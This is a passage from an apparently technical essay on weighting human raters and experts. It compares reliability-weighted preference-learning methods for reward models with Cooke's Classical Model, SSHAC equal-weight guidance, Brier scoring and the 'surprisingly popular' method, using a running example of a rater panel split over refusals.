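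$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

Training then uses $w$ as a soft label. A rater's reliability is the average $w$ over their judgments, and $w$ and the reliability estimate update each other as training goes on.

Suppose the policy assigns a 90% probability to complying being better, and one of the panel's dissenters, with a reliability of 0.75, votes to refuse. Then $w = 0.25$, so the vote for refusing becomes a training target that favours complying by three to one. If the policy had instead assigned 90% to refusing being better, $w$ would be 0.96. The minority's influence therefore depends on how much probability the starting model already gives to its view. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

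On MultiPref, their method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. In their main experiments, they used data without rater identities and treated all the labels as coming from one "virtual" rater. In a test with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, which were defined as agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, put reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model instead. The chance that rater $s$ prefers A to B becomes

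$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_A - r_B)\big),$$

where $\beta_s$ runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for a random one to −1 for an "adversarial" one. This model expects mistakes on close calls, so disagreeing about a pair with a large reward gap costs a rater more. If all gaps are the same size, $\beta_s$ turns negative once a person disagrees with the fitted rewards more than half the time, as the panel's dissenters do with 24 contested comparisons. Someone who sincerely holds the opposite values and someone who sabotages the data get the same score.

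Shejole and colleagues tested the model on questions with correct answers. In the larger dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. The model ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. Its advantage became large only when the researchers added many artificial spammers.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) weight each comparison rather than each rater. A comparison keeps a weight of 1 if the policy agrees with its label or contradicts it only mildly. Stronger contradictions lower the weight, and a comparison weighted below one half pushes the policy away from its label. The researchers write that the penalty "concentrates on the minority that does not fit".

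They randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a public dataset. At the highest rate, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, while their method won 55.1%. But at least half of the labels it marked as suspect were correct. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable with one judgment per comparison. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true rewards, and thought each label had a 50% chance of being flipped, would misclassify a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the reward gap. This probability is 30% at the panel's gap of 0.85.

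Random flips are also easier to handle than the panel's disagreements. The panel's dissenters depart from the majority whenever one answer is a refusal, so their "errors" depend on a feature of the answers. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the method's estimation error was 40% lower than DPO's when flips were random but only 21% lower when flips depended on a feature. They note that such flips can point the initial fit in the wrong direction, a case their guarantees don't cover.

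### What the win rates leave out

Except for the face-age study, the evidence that these methods improve training consists mainly of win rates from AI judges. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, and Luo and colleagues used a reward model. Apart from any bias in the judges, a win rate averages one judge's verdicts over general prompts. If the judge sides with a majority that prefers compliance, a policy that always complies gets the top score on the contested prompts, and a policy that sometimes refuses loses points. A method could therefore raise its win rate by overriding the minority more thoroughly. Testing for that would require asking the raters on each side separately what they think of the trained policy's answers.

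### Careless raters and dissenting ones

Agreement-based weights help when a comparison has a right answer and bad raters make mistakes independently, as people who click at random do. Raters who share values dissent together, and if they are in the minority, these weights reduce their influence because they apply those values consistently.

Even when some raters really are spammers, the benefit depends on how they behave. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three filters, including MACE, on two datasets that still contained known spammers. In one, 123 people had labelled the same 350 items for safety, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of them as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers had answered a survey about their work, and 40 were marked as spammers. The filters scored each person from their answers and removed the lowest scorers.

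On the safety data, two filters classified people slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed only the worst-scoring few percent. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers drifted away from the genuine participants' answers, because the filters were removing people who disagreed.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out were less random than genuine participants and tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others quite often, so filters based only on agreement missed simulated spammers of this kind. In preference data, a rater who picks the longer response without reading could earn a high weight if most raters like long responses, while a careful rater who prefers short ones would lose weight.

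One remedy is to stop assuming that each item has a single true label. Ivey and colleagues' model infers a separate true label for each group of raters. If the panel's three dissenters formed a known group, the model would infer "refuse" for them and "comply" for the others, and all ten would count as accurate. The developer would still have to decide how to use the two labels. The developer would also have to specify the groups in advance and collect enough judgments from each. In the simulations, five judgments per item were enough to recover a 30% minority's labels with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority needed more than 15. On real data, grouping raters by demographics improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

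*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) offers a correction that works with both majority vote and Dawid–Skene. Demographic parity means that the pooled labels are positive equally often for different groups. This protects the people the labels are about but does nothing specific for raters who hold a minority view.

Developers can also judge raters by measures other than agreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that preference data typically have no true label, and propose measuring self-consistency instead. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at how long people spend on each item and giving them unambiguous test questions with known answers, which can reveal a rater's mistakes without comparing their views on refusals with those of the other nine.

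## Weighting experts by test questions in nuclear and environmental risk

Risk analysts also have to combine the judgments of people who disagree. They can't run an experiment to learn how much ice Antarctica will lose this century, or burst a working reactor's containment building to learn what pressure it withstands, so they ask experts, whose answers often differ widely. Since the late 1980s, some analysts have weighted these experts by their results on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. The weights don't depend on agreement, so an expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel can still get the most weight.

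The best-known method of this kind is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced in 1987. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) list applications to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, air pollution and ice sheets. The method also supported decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

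### Test questions and ranges

Test questions come from the experts' own field. In a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts answered 14 test questions. For one question, they estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained Salmonella. The answer was 200. Most studies use few questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) re-scored 45 published studies, which had between 7 and 21 questions, with a median of 10.

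Experts give three numbers for each question instead of one best guess. They choose a low value they think has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a median that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that has a 95% chance of being above the truth. The low and high values form a 90% range.

The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins: below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, and above it. Over many questions, the true values should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If far more than 10% of them fall outside the range, the expert is overconfident.

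### The calibration score

The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match those percentages. Let $n_k$ be the number of true values in bin $k$, $N$ the number of questions and $p_k$ the expected share. Then

$$T = 2\sum_{k=1}^{4} n_k \ln\frac{n_k}{N p_k}, \qquad C = 1 - F(T),$$

where $F$ is the chi-squared distribution function with three degrees of freedom, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. $T$ is zero if the counts match the expected ones exactly, and grows as they diverge. The score $C$ is a p-value. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

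With ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Suppose that an expert called Anna has counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then

$$T = 2\left(2\ln\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 8\ln\tfrac{4}{4.5}\right) \approx 0.89,$$

which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest score anyone can get with ten questions, because half a true value can't fall into a bin. Another expert, Carmen, has counts of 4, 1, 2 and 3, so her 90% ranges contained only three of the ten true values. Her $T$ is 21.1 and her score is about 0.0001.

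Overconfidence is common even among specialists. Cooke and colleagues reviewed the results of 530 experts, and about three quarters scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

### From scores to a weighted pool

Calibration alone would reward experts for ranges that are too wide to be useful. The Classical Model therefore also computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges:

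$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the width of bin $k$ on question $i$, as a share of the full range, which covers every number the experts gave and the true value, plus 10% on each side. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the full range gets an information score of zero. If an expert's range is already narrow, halving it adds about 0.6 to the score.

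An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w \propto \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two more experts, Boris and Dora, join Anna and Carmen. All four give the same medians, but Dora's ranges are twice as wide as Anna's, three times as wide as Boris's and six times as wide as Carmen's. Without a cut-off, the weights are as follows.

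| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 81% |
| Boris | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 17% |
| Carmen | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.47 | 0.03% |

Carmen's narrow ranges give her nearly three times Anna's information score, but Anna's calibration score is more than 8,000 times Carmen's. Dora's ranges contained every true value but were so wide that she gets almost no weight.

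The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions rather than the numbers they gave. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in, while averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

Analysts usually choose the cut-off by trial. For each possible value, they compute the weighted pool and score it on the test questions as if it were another expert. They then keep the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. If the cut-off in the example were 0.5, Boris and Carmen would drop out and Anna would have 98% of the weight.

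### Reactors and ice sheets

One of the main uses of the Classical Model in the 1990s was nuclear safety work with the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An earlier NRC project, NUREG-1150, dealt with the same kind of problem without performance weights. Its analysts needed to know the pressure at which the containment building of Peach Bottom 2, a boiling water reactor, would fail in an accident. A group of experts assigned probabilities to five possible pressures.

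The experts first had to settle what the question meant. According to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), they debated whether there was one true but unknown failure pressure or the pressure would vary from one failure to another. The NUREG-1150 report said that each expert had interpreted the task somewhat differently. The group eventually treated the variation between failures as small and dropped it from the analysis. NUREG-1150's method was to average experts' distributions with equal weights, which does not correct for such differences in interpretation.

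For ice sheets, the main example is a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues of how much melting ice will add to sea levels. Cooke and colleagues analysed data from this project covering 20 experts and 16 test questions. The team spent more time agreeing on the best set of questions than coming up with them, and the experts' weights turned out to depend heavily on which questions the analysts used.

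Replacing a few test questions could change which scientist determines the whole estimate. Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from 13 of the 16 questions at a time, which can be done in 560 ways. Twelve of the experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had a weight of 1 with some sets of questions and 0 with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate performance weighting as a method, but not any particular set of weights.

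### Performance weights against equal weights

Comparing performance weights with equal weights on the questions used to set them would be circular. Performance weights favour the experts who did best on those questions, and the analyst has also tuned the cut-off to the same questions, while equal weights don't use them. In a 2008 comment on the Classical Model, the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether its advantage would hold on new questions.

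Cooke and colleagues answer with data from 49 studies conducted after 2006, which included 530 experts and 580 test questions. They used about 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test the pooled estimates. They averaged the results over every possible split, so a study with ten questions had 45 splits into eight and two.

Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in 42 or more studies would be about 2 in 10 million. The product was typically 63% higher with performance weights. It was about twice as high in studies where the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the others.

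The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. Performance-weighted pools averaged a calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted pools. A perfectly calibrated pool should average about 0.5, so Cooke and colleagues conclude that their method adds information "without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

That conclusion seems too generous. In a typical study, each score comes from only two or three questions, so even a perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.55. If a pool's medians are unbiased and the questions are independent, an average of 0.54 corresponds to 90% ranges that contain the truth about 88% of the time, and an average of 0.43 to ranges that contain it only about 75% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that performance weighting makes the ranges noticeably overconfident. Whether the extra precision is worth it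 depends on the decision. For a reactor or a sea wall, underestimating the extremes can be much worse than having a vague estimate.

### How much performance weights reduce error

Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number predictions. In the ground beef example, where the true value was 200, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533. Pooling the experts' distributions gave a median quite close to the true value, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

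Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% improvement in their abstract and a 65% reduction in error in the text. But the performance-weighted pool's error is $1/1.65 \approx 0.61$ times the error from averaging medians, so the reduction is about 39%.

Most of this reduction comes from pooling the distributions with equal weights, which already gives an error ratio of 1.46, a reduction of about 32%. Switching to performance weights reduces the error by about another 12%. These predictions also seem to concern the same questions that set the weights, so performance weights could help less on new questions. Asking experts for ranges and pooling them properly is therefore the safer part of the advice, and it needs no test questions.

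### Skill or luck

The case for performance weights depends on whether experts differ in skill. If their scores on the test questions differ only by luck, the high scorers will do no better than anyone else on the questions that matter.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts really differ in skill by shuffling their answers. For each question in a study, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers among the panel, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everyone's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the real experts, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that differences in skill are absent in about a fifth of studies.

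This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions measure the differences too poorly for performance weights to improve on equal weights.

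The calibration score is noisy. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts have independent results, there is a 50% chance that one will score more than twice as high as the other, and a 10% chance that one will score more than ten times as high. The Classical Model turns those ratios directly into weights, even though the experts are equally good.

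Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader version of this argument in 2015. They doubted that unequal weights bring much benefit, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. A measure may be reliable without being valid if the test questions require different knowledge from the real ones. Someone could know last year's Salmonella figures well and still be poor at judging how an infection spreads. The 42 wins partly address this objection, since they show that the scores carry over to other test questions. They can't show that the scores carry over to questions without known answers, and testing preference raters has the same problem.

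### Gaming the score

Calleo notes two more objections from Clemen's comment and a 2011 paper by Flandoli and colleagues. One is that the weights are sensitive to the choice of test questions, as the ice sheet study illustrates. The other is that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, one that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

An expert could exploit this without knowing much, by answering every question dishonestly. With ten questions, the expert gives one range that is certainly too high and one that is certainly too low. The other eight ranges are enormous, with medians that are certainly too high on four questions and certainly too low on four. The counts are then 1, 4, 4 and 1, which earns the maximum score of 0.83.

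The information score limits this trick because it gives little weight to enormous ranges. An analyst who interviews the experts would also notice such strange answers. Still, the example shows that the calibration score measures only how often the true values fall into each bin, not whether the expert knew anything about a particular question.

### Related test questions

Calleo's own criticism is that the p-value assumes the test questions are independent. Analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years, and an unexpected event can affect all the answers at once. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If violence had unexpectedly risen worldwide that year, many of the true values would have landed above the experts' ranges, and the score would have counted that one surprise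 up to eight times.

Calleo simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated and counted how often they scored below 0.05. This should happen about 5% of the time.

| Test questions | Unrelated questions | Strongly related questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

Adding related questions makes the problem worse, because the apparent evidence against an expert grows faster than the real evidence. Calibrated experts with little specific knowledge also get low scores more often than well-informed ones, because they are more exposed to a surprise shared across questions.

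The simplest correction is to divide $T$ by a "design effect" $\delta$, which measures how much the questions overlap. The effective number of questions is then $N/\delta$. If $\delta$ were 2 in the four-person example, the ten questions would count as only five. Carmen's calibration score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.014. Anna's weight would fall from 81% to 57%, and Boris's would rise from 17% to 38%. Existing software offers this adjustment, called "calibration power", but no principled way to choose its value.

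In Calleo's 45 published studies, assuming a design effect of just 1.25 moves more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies. With a design effect of 2, that share rises to 44%, and a different expert gets the most weight in 9% of the studies. Calleo could estimate the overlap between questions directly in three social science studies, where 21, 18 and 20 questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, respectively. These estimates depend on how widely a shared surprise is assumed to affect the questions. Under other assumptions, the 21 questions were equivalent to between 8 and 15 independent ones.

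In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the Classical Model gave one of them 98% of the weight. The weights depend only on how experts compare with each other, so the least bad expert can dominate the estimate even when the whole panel is weak. Correcting for related questions raised that expert's score to 0.047, but the same expert still received 85% of the weight.

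Related questions also weaken the evidence from the 42 wins. If an analyst splits related questions at random, the same unexpected outcome can affect both the questions that set the weights and the questions that test those weights. An expert who happened to anticipate that outcome will do well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. Cooke and colleagues split questions without regard to how they were related, so their results may overstate how well performance weights work on new topics.

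However, fixing the p-value didn't improve predictions. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 test questions and then predicted 40 new quantities. Weights based on corrected scores did about as well as ordinary performance weights, or slightly worse. The ordinary scores were too low for everyone, but most of the experts who received low weights as a result were badly calibrated.

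The cut-off made a much bigger difference. Without it, performance weights reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cut-off, which left little more than one expert with any real weight, the error ranged from 6% lower to slightly higher. Calleo built lasting differences in skill into these simulations, so they favour performance weights more than a real panel might. But they still suggest that analysts should be wary of tuning the cut-off, since tuning discards most of the panel to gain a better score on a few known answers.

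### Equal weights in earthquake studies

American guidance on earthquake risk takes a different approach to expert disagreement. In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend better methods. In its 1997 report (Budnitz et al.), the committee concluded that such differences came mainly from how analysts ran the studies rather than from technical disagreements.

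The committee aimed to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if all of it took part in the study. It treated a panel of experts as a sample of that community. The SSHAC process is therefore meant to describe what the field as a whole knows and where its members disagree, whereas the Classical Model is meant to identify the people who are best at judging uncertainty, even if they are unusual.

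For the most contentious issues, a small team organizes the panel's discussions and takes responsibility for the final result. The experts compare all the available models and data instead of defending their own. Each expert first gives a personal estimate, then estimates the distribution of views in the wider community. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), Budnitz and colleagues write that experts who disagree about the science find it much easier to agree on how to describe their field's disagreement. Similarly, in the committee's trial workshops, experts named different models when they had to choose only one, but assigned remarkably similar weights when they could spread them over several.

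If the experts can't agree on a description, the committee prefers equal weights, but only if the experts are equally credible, the panel represents the wider community, and the experts are independent of each other or, more realistically, share information to the same degree. The discussions are meant to create these conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments. Equal weights also spare the team from having to pick the best expert, a choice that would be hard to defend before a regulator.

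The Classical Model's data cast doubt on the idea that careful selection makes experts equally credible. Cooke and colleagues' panels were also made up of selected specialists, and their calibration scores were very uneven. The SSHAC process relies on discussion and challenge to correct overconfidence. This may work, but the team can't check it directly without test questions, which the Classical Model uses to measure overconfidence.

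### Outliers

The committee allows unequal weights when an expert's view is rarer among specialists than on the panel. Its example is an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale would occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5, but if only one in a hundred specialists holds it, the committee suggests 1/100.

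A single high estimate can dominate an average of small probabilities. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the estimate of the first four. Reducing the fifth expert's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 lowers the average to about 1 in 9,100, which is still 11 times their estimate.

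The team can also remove experts who don't do the work or who insist on promoting their own model, under rules it discusses with the panel in advance. In rare cases, it can abandon fixed weights. For example, if two experts disagree because only one trusts a piece of evidence, the team can judge where that evidence is relevant and draw its own combined curve. The team must then publish the original estimates and its reasons, so that others can check the judgment.

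The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) defines the aim as representing the "technically defensible interpretations" instead of the community's views. The experts who build the hazard model must consider all relevant data and models, but they don't have to include every view. The weights now mainly apply to models, and the experts must document their reasons for each weight and for leaving any model out. They must exclude views they find indefensible, and the NRC warns against giving such views a small weight for the sake of inclusiveness, partly because this can have unforeseen effects on the results. They would therefore have to exclude the 1-in-100 estimate above if the fifth expert had no good argument for it.

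The decision about what counts as defensible is therefore very important. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of views, so it relies on a documented process and on independent reviewers who follow the project throughout. If the team and the reviewers share a blind spot, they could follow every step and still exclude a correct minority view.

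A lone dissenter's influence therefore varies between these methods. In the Classical Model, one specialist out of a hundred could determine the whole estimate by doing best on the test questions, or have no influence after doing badly. Under the 1997 SSHAC guidance, the same person's view would get a weight of about 1%. Under the 2018 guidance, the team would judge the arguments for that view and weight it by their strength.

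## Using test questions to weight preference raters

Test questions for preference raters have to ask about something other than the contested judgment. Scientists can eventually check a forecast of sea-level rise against the sea level, but no later measurement will show which raters were right about whether a model should refuse a request. The developer must therefore decide whether a good score on the test questions is a reason to give a rater more weight on refusals. As of December 2026, no published study appears to use the Classical Model to weight raters for a reward model, so the evidence comes from related uses of test questions.

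### What a test question could ask

Developers could test raters on their factual knowledge, how well they follow written instructions, how often they agree with labels that experts have settled, or how well they predict other people's judgments.

For a factual test, a developer might plant a wrong drug dose in an answer and ask raters whether the answer contains an error. This measures knowledge and attention, and doing well is a good reason to trust a rater more about errors in the same field. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for what raters know and can judge. But factual knowledge doesn't give anyone's values more authority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) similarly distinguishes medical labelling, which requires medical training, from setting a community's norms, where all members'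 views matter.

Knowledge also varies by subject. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, pooled seven language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They set the weights on a fifth of the questions, using a scoring method inspired by Cooke's, and tested them on the rest. On the harder of two exams, equal weights gave 83.8% accuracy, one overall weight per model gave 87.0%, and separate weights for each subject gave 87.8%. The best single model scored 88.0%, so weighting helped mainly by discounting weak models.

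A test of compliance uses cases that have a clear answer under the written instructions. For example, if the instructions require answers in the user's language, an answer in another language should lose. A good score shows that a rater has read the rules and can apply them, which matters if the developer wants labels that extend its own policy, but it is weak evidence of what the public wants. A rater may understand a rule and disagree with it, so the developer should ask raters separately what the policy requires and which answer they prefer.

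Agreement with an expert's labels is harder to interpret, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the usual basis for quality control in industry. In their model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. The chance of matching the expert is

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the rater's careful preferences match the expert's, from −1 for complete opposites to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the expert sides with the seven on the example panel. The dissenters match the expert on thirty comparisons and oppose the expert on ten, so $\bar{c} = 0.5$. They are fully careful, and they agree with the expert 75% of the time. A member of the majority who clicked at random on half of the comparisons would have $\bar{c} = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and would also agree 75% of the time.

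Expert checks are expensive too. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater on three of the four datasets they examined, because most comparisons in those datasets are close calls. They point out that a company that could afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead.

A developer can avoid confusing dissent with carelessness by testing raters only on comparisons that people on every side agree about, like the panel's other thirty. Dissenters then score as well as anyone. But careful raters will all score close to 100%, so these questions help remove people who click at random but barely help rank everyone else.

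### Forecasting other people's judgments

On contested material, the closest thing to a test question is asking raters to predict what users prefer. The developer polls a large sample of users on some comparisons and asks raters to predict the results. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats such predictions as estimates of a group's average judgment, which is a different task from giving one's own judgment. A rater who always prefers refusal can still correctly predict that 70% of users will prefer compliance.

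A developer who wants evidence of public opinion, one of the purposes Coyne distinguishes, has reason to give more weight to the predictions of good forecasters. But their skill isn't a reason to give more weight to their own votes, because knowing what other people want doesn't make someone's values more representative or better.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, blur this difference. In the closest existing method to performance weights for preference data, raters give the probability that one answer is better, and customers later reveal which they prefer. After each round, the method multiplies every rater's weight by

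$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{rater's average squared error}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights change. Hao and Duan prove that the pool's average error approaches that of the best single rater. They tested the method only on simulated raters.

Suppose the example panel judges comparisons like its original forty in every round, and customers prefer the answer that complies whenever the request is contested. Each rater gives 90% to the answer they favour. The dissenters' average squared error is 0.21, and the other raters' is 0.01. With the $\alpha$ that Hao and Duan recommend for ten raters and 100 rounds, the dissenters' share of the weight falls from 30% to about 2%.

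Hao and Duan also prove that raters maximize their long-term weight by answering honestly. But their proof assumes that raters prefer what they expect customers to prefer. A dissenter who knows that customers want compliance has to choose between stating their own view and keeping their weight.

### Scoring probabilities

If raters give probabilities, a developer can distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one. The Brier score does this with squared errors. For a yes-or-no question, the version that Hanea, Burgman and colleagues use in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* is

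$$B = 2(p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the rater gave to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The score runs from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. A rater who gives an 80% chance that an answer contains an error scores 0.08 if it does and 1.28 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% earns 0.5.

Suppose the rater really believes 80%. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of

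$$0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 1.28 = 0.32.$$

Claiming certainty would give 0.40, and reporting 50% would give 0.50. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, unlike the Classical Model's calibration score.

One way to turn average scores into weights is

$$w_j \propto e^{-\tau B_j},$$

where $B_j$ is rater $j$'s average score and $\tau$ controls how much the differences matter. When $\tau$ is 0, everyone gets the same weight. When it is very large, the best scorer gets nearly everything. Zheng and Zhang use the same form with a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely.

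Short tests rank people unreliably. If one rater always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, and another always says 70% and is right 70% of the time, their expected scores are 0.32 and 0.42, where lower is better. If their errors are independent, the less knowledgeable rater will get the better score on about one in five 20-question tests and about one in twenty 100-question tests. At $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.10 matters little, because the rater with the worse score gets 90% of the other's weight. At $\tau = 20$, that rater gets only 14%, so an unlucky test can leave the more knowledgeable rater with very little weight.

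Asking raters how sure they are is no substitute for testing them. Hanea and colleagues found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy among participants in a forecasting tournament on world events.

Raters can also differ in how they use a rating scale, with some giving mostly high scores and others spreading theirs out. Raj's *PEBS* estimates a correction for each rater, which reduces the error in predicting new ratings by 8.6% compared with a single correction shared by all raters. This is also called calibration, but it changes how the developer interprets a rater's scores rather than how much weight that rater gets.

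### Weighting only the factual part

Many contested judgments mix a factual question with a question of values. A developer can use test scores for the factual part without letting them decide the rest:

1. Split the judgment in two. For a risky request, raters estimate how many in 1,000 people who make it would use the answer to hurt someone. They then say how much risk they would accept.
2. Write test questions with known answers on the same subject as the factual part. Have people from each side of the dispute check them for wording that favours one side.
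3. Ask all raters for probabilities and calculate their Brier scores.
4. Set the weights on one part of the test questions and compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one on the rest. Repeat this with different splits, keeping related questions together. Use equal weights unless the weighted pool does clearly better.
5. Use the weights to pool the factual estimates, show raters the result, and ask which answer they prefer. Don't use the test scores to weight these votes.

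Suppose the panel's three dissenters estimate that 20 in 1,000 people would misuse an answer, and the other seven estimate 2 in 1,000. If all ten would refuse above a risk of 10 in 1,000, they disagree only about the facts. Equal weights give a pooled estimate of 7.4, which favours complying. If the dissenters get half of the total weight because they do much better on the test questions, the estimate rises to 11, which favours refusing, and the minority prevails because of its knowledge.

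Suppose the dissenters would refuse above 1 in 1,000 and the others only above 25 in 1,000. Both pooled estimates lie between those limits, so the vote stays at seven to three whichever the developer uses, and test scores can't resolve the disagreement.

The separate check in step 4 matters because performance weights don't always help. Hanea and colleagues cite a review in which performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 expert studies. In the tournament, where most questions were about geopolitics, the researchers put the previous year's best forecasters in one group. That group did better than the others, though not significantly. Weighting its members with the Classical Model improved the results slightly more, but again not significantly, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

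A more basic weakness is that developers rarely know how many people misuse an answer, so they can't test raters on the quantity that matters. They have to ask about related facts instead, such as whether a mixture is toxic or whether the information is already in textbooks. A rater could know all of these and still misjudge how many people would misuse the answer.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

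Sometimes a minority knows something the majority doesn't, and the developer has no test questions that would reveal it. The psychologist Dražen Prelec has developed methods that credit such minorities without an answer key. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with a question about whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. It is west, though most people think otherwise. In their example, 30% of people answer "west" and expect only 15% of others to agree. The other 70% answer "east" and expect 90% to agree. The average prediction for "west" is therefore

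$$0.3 \times 15\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 11.5\%.$$

Since 30% actually chose it, "west" is surprisingly popular, and the method selects it over the majority's answer.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) explains why this works using two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% of people say so. In the other, it isn't, but 60% still say it is. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes". If only 60% do, "yes" is less popular than predicted, and "no" is correct. The paper proves that under these assumptions, with enough people, the method always finds the answer that the available evidence best supports.

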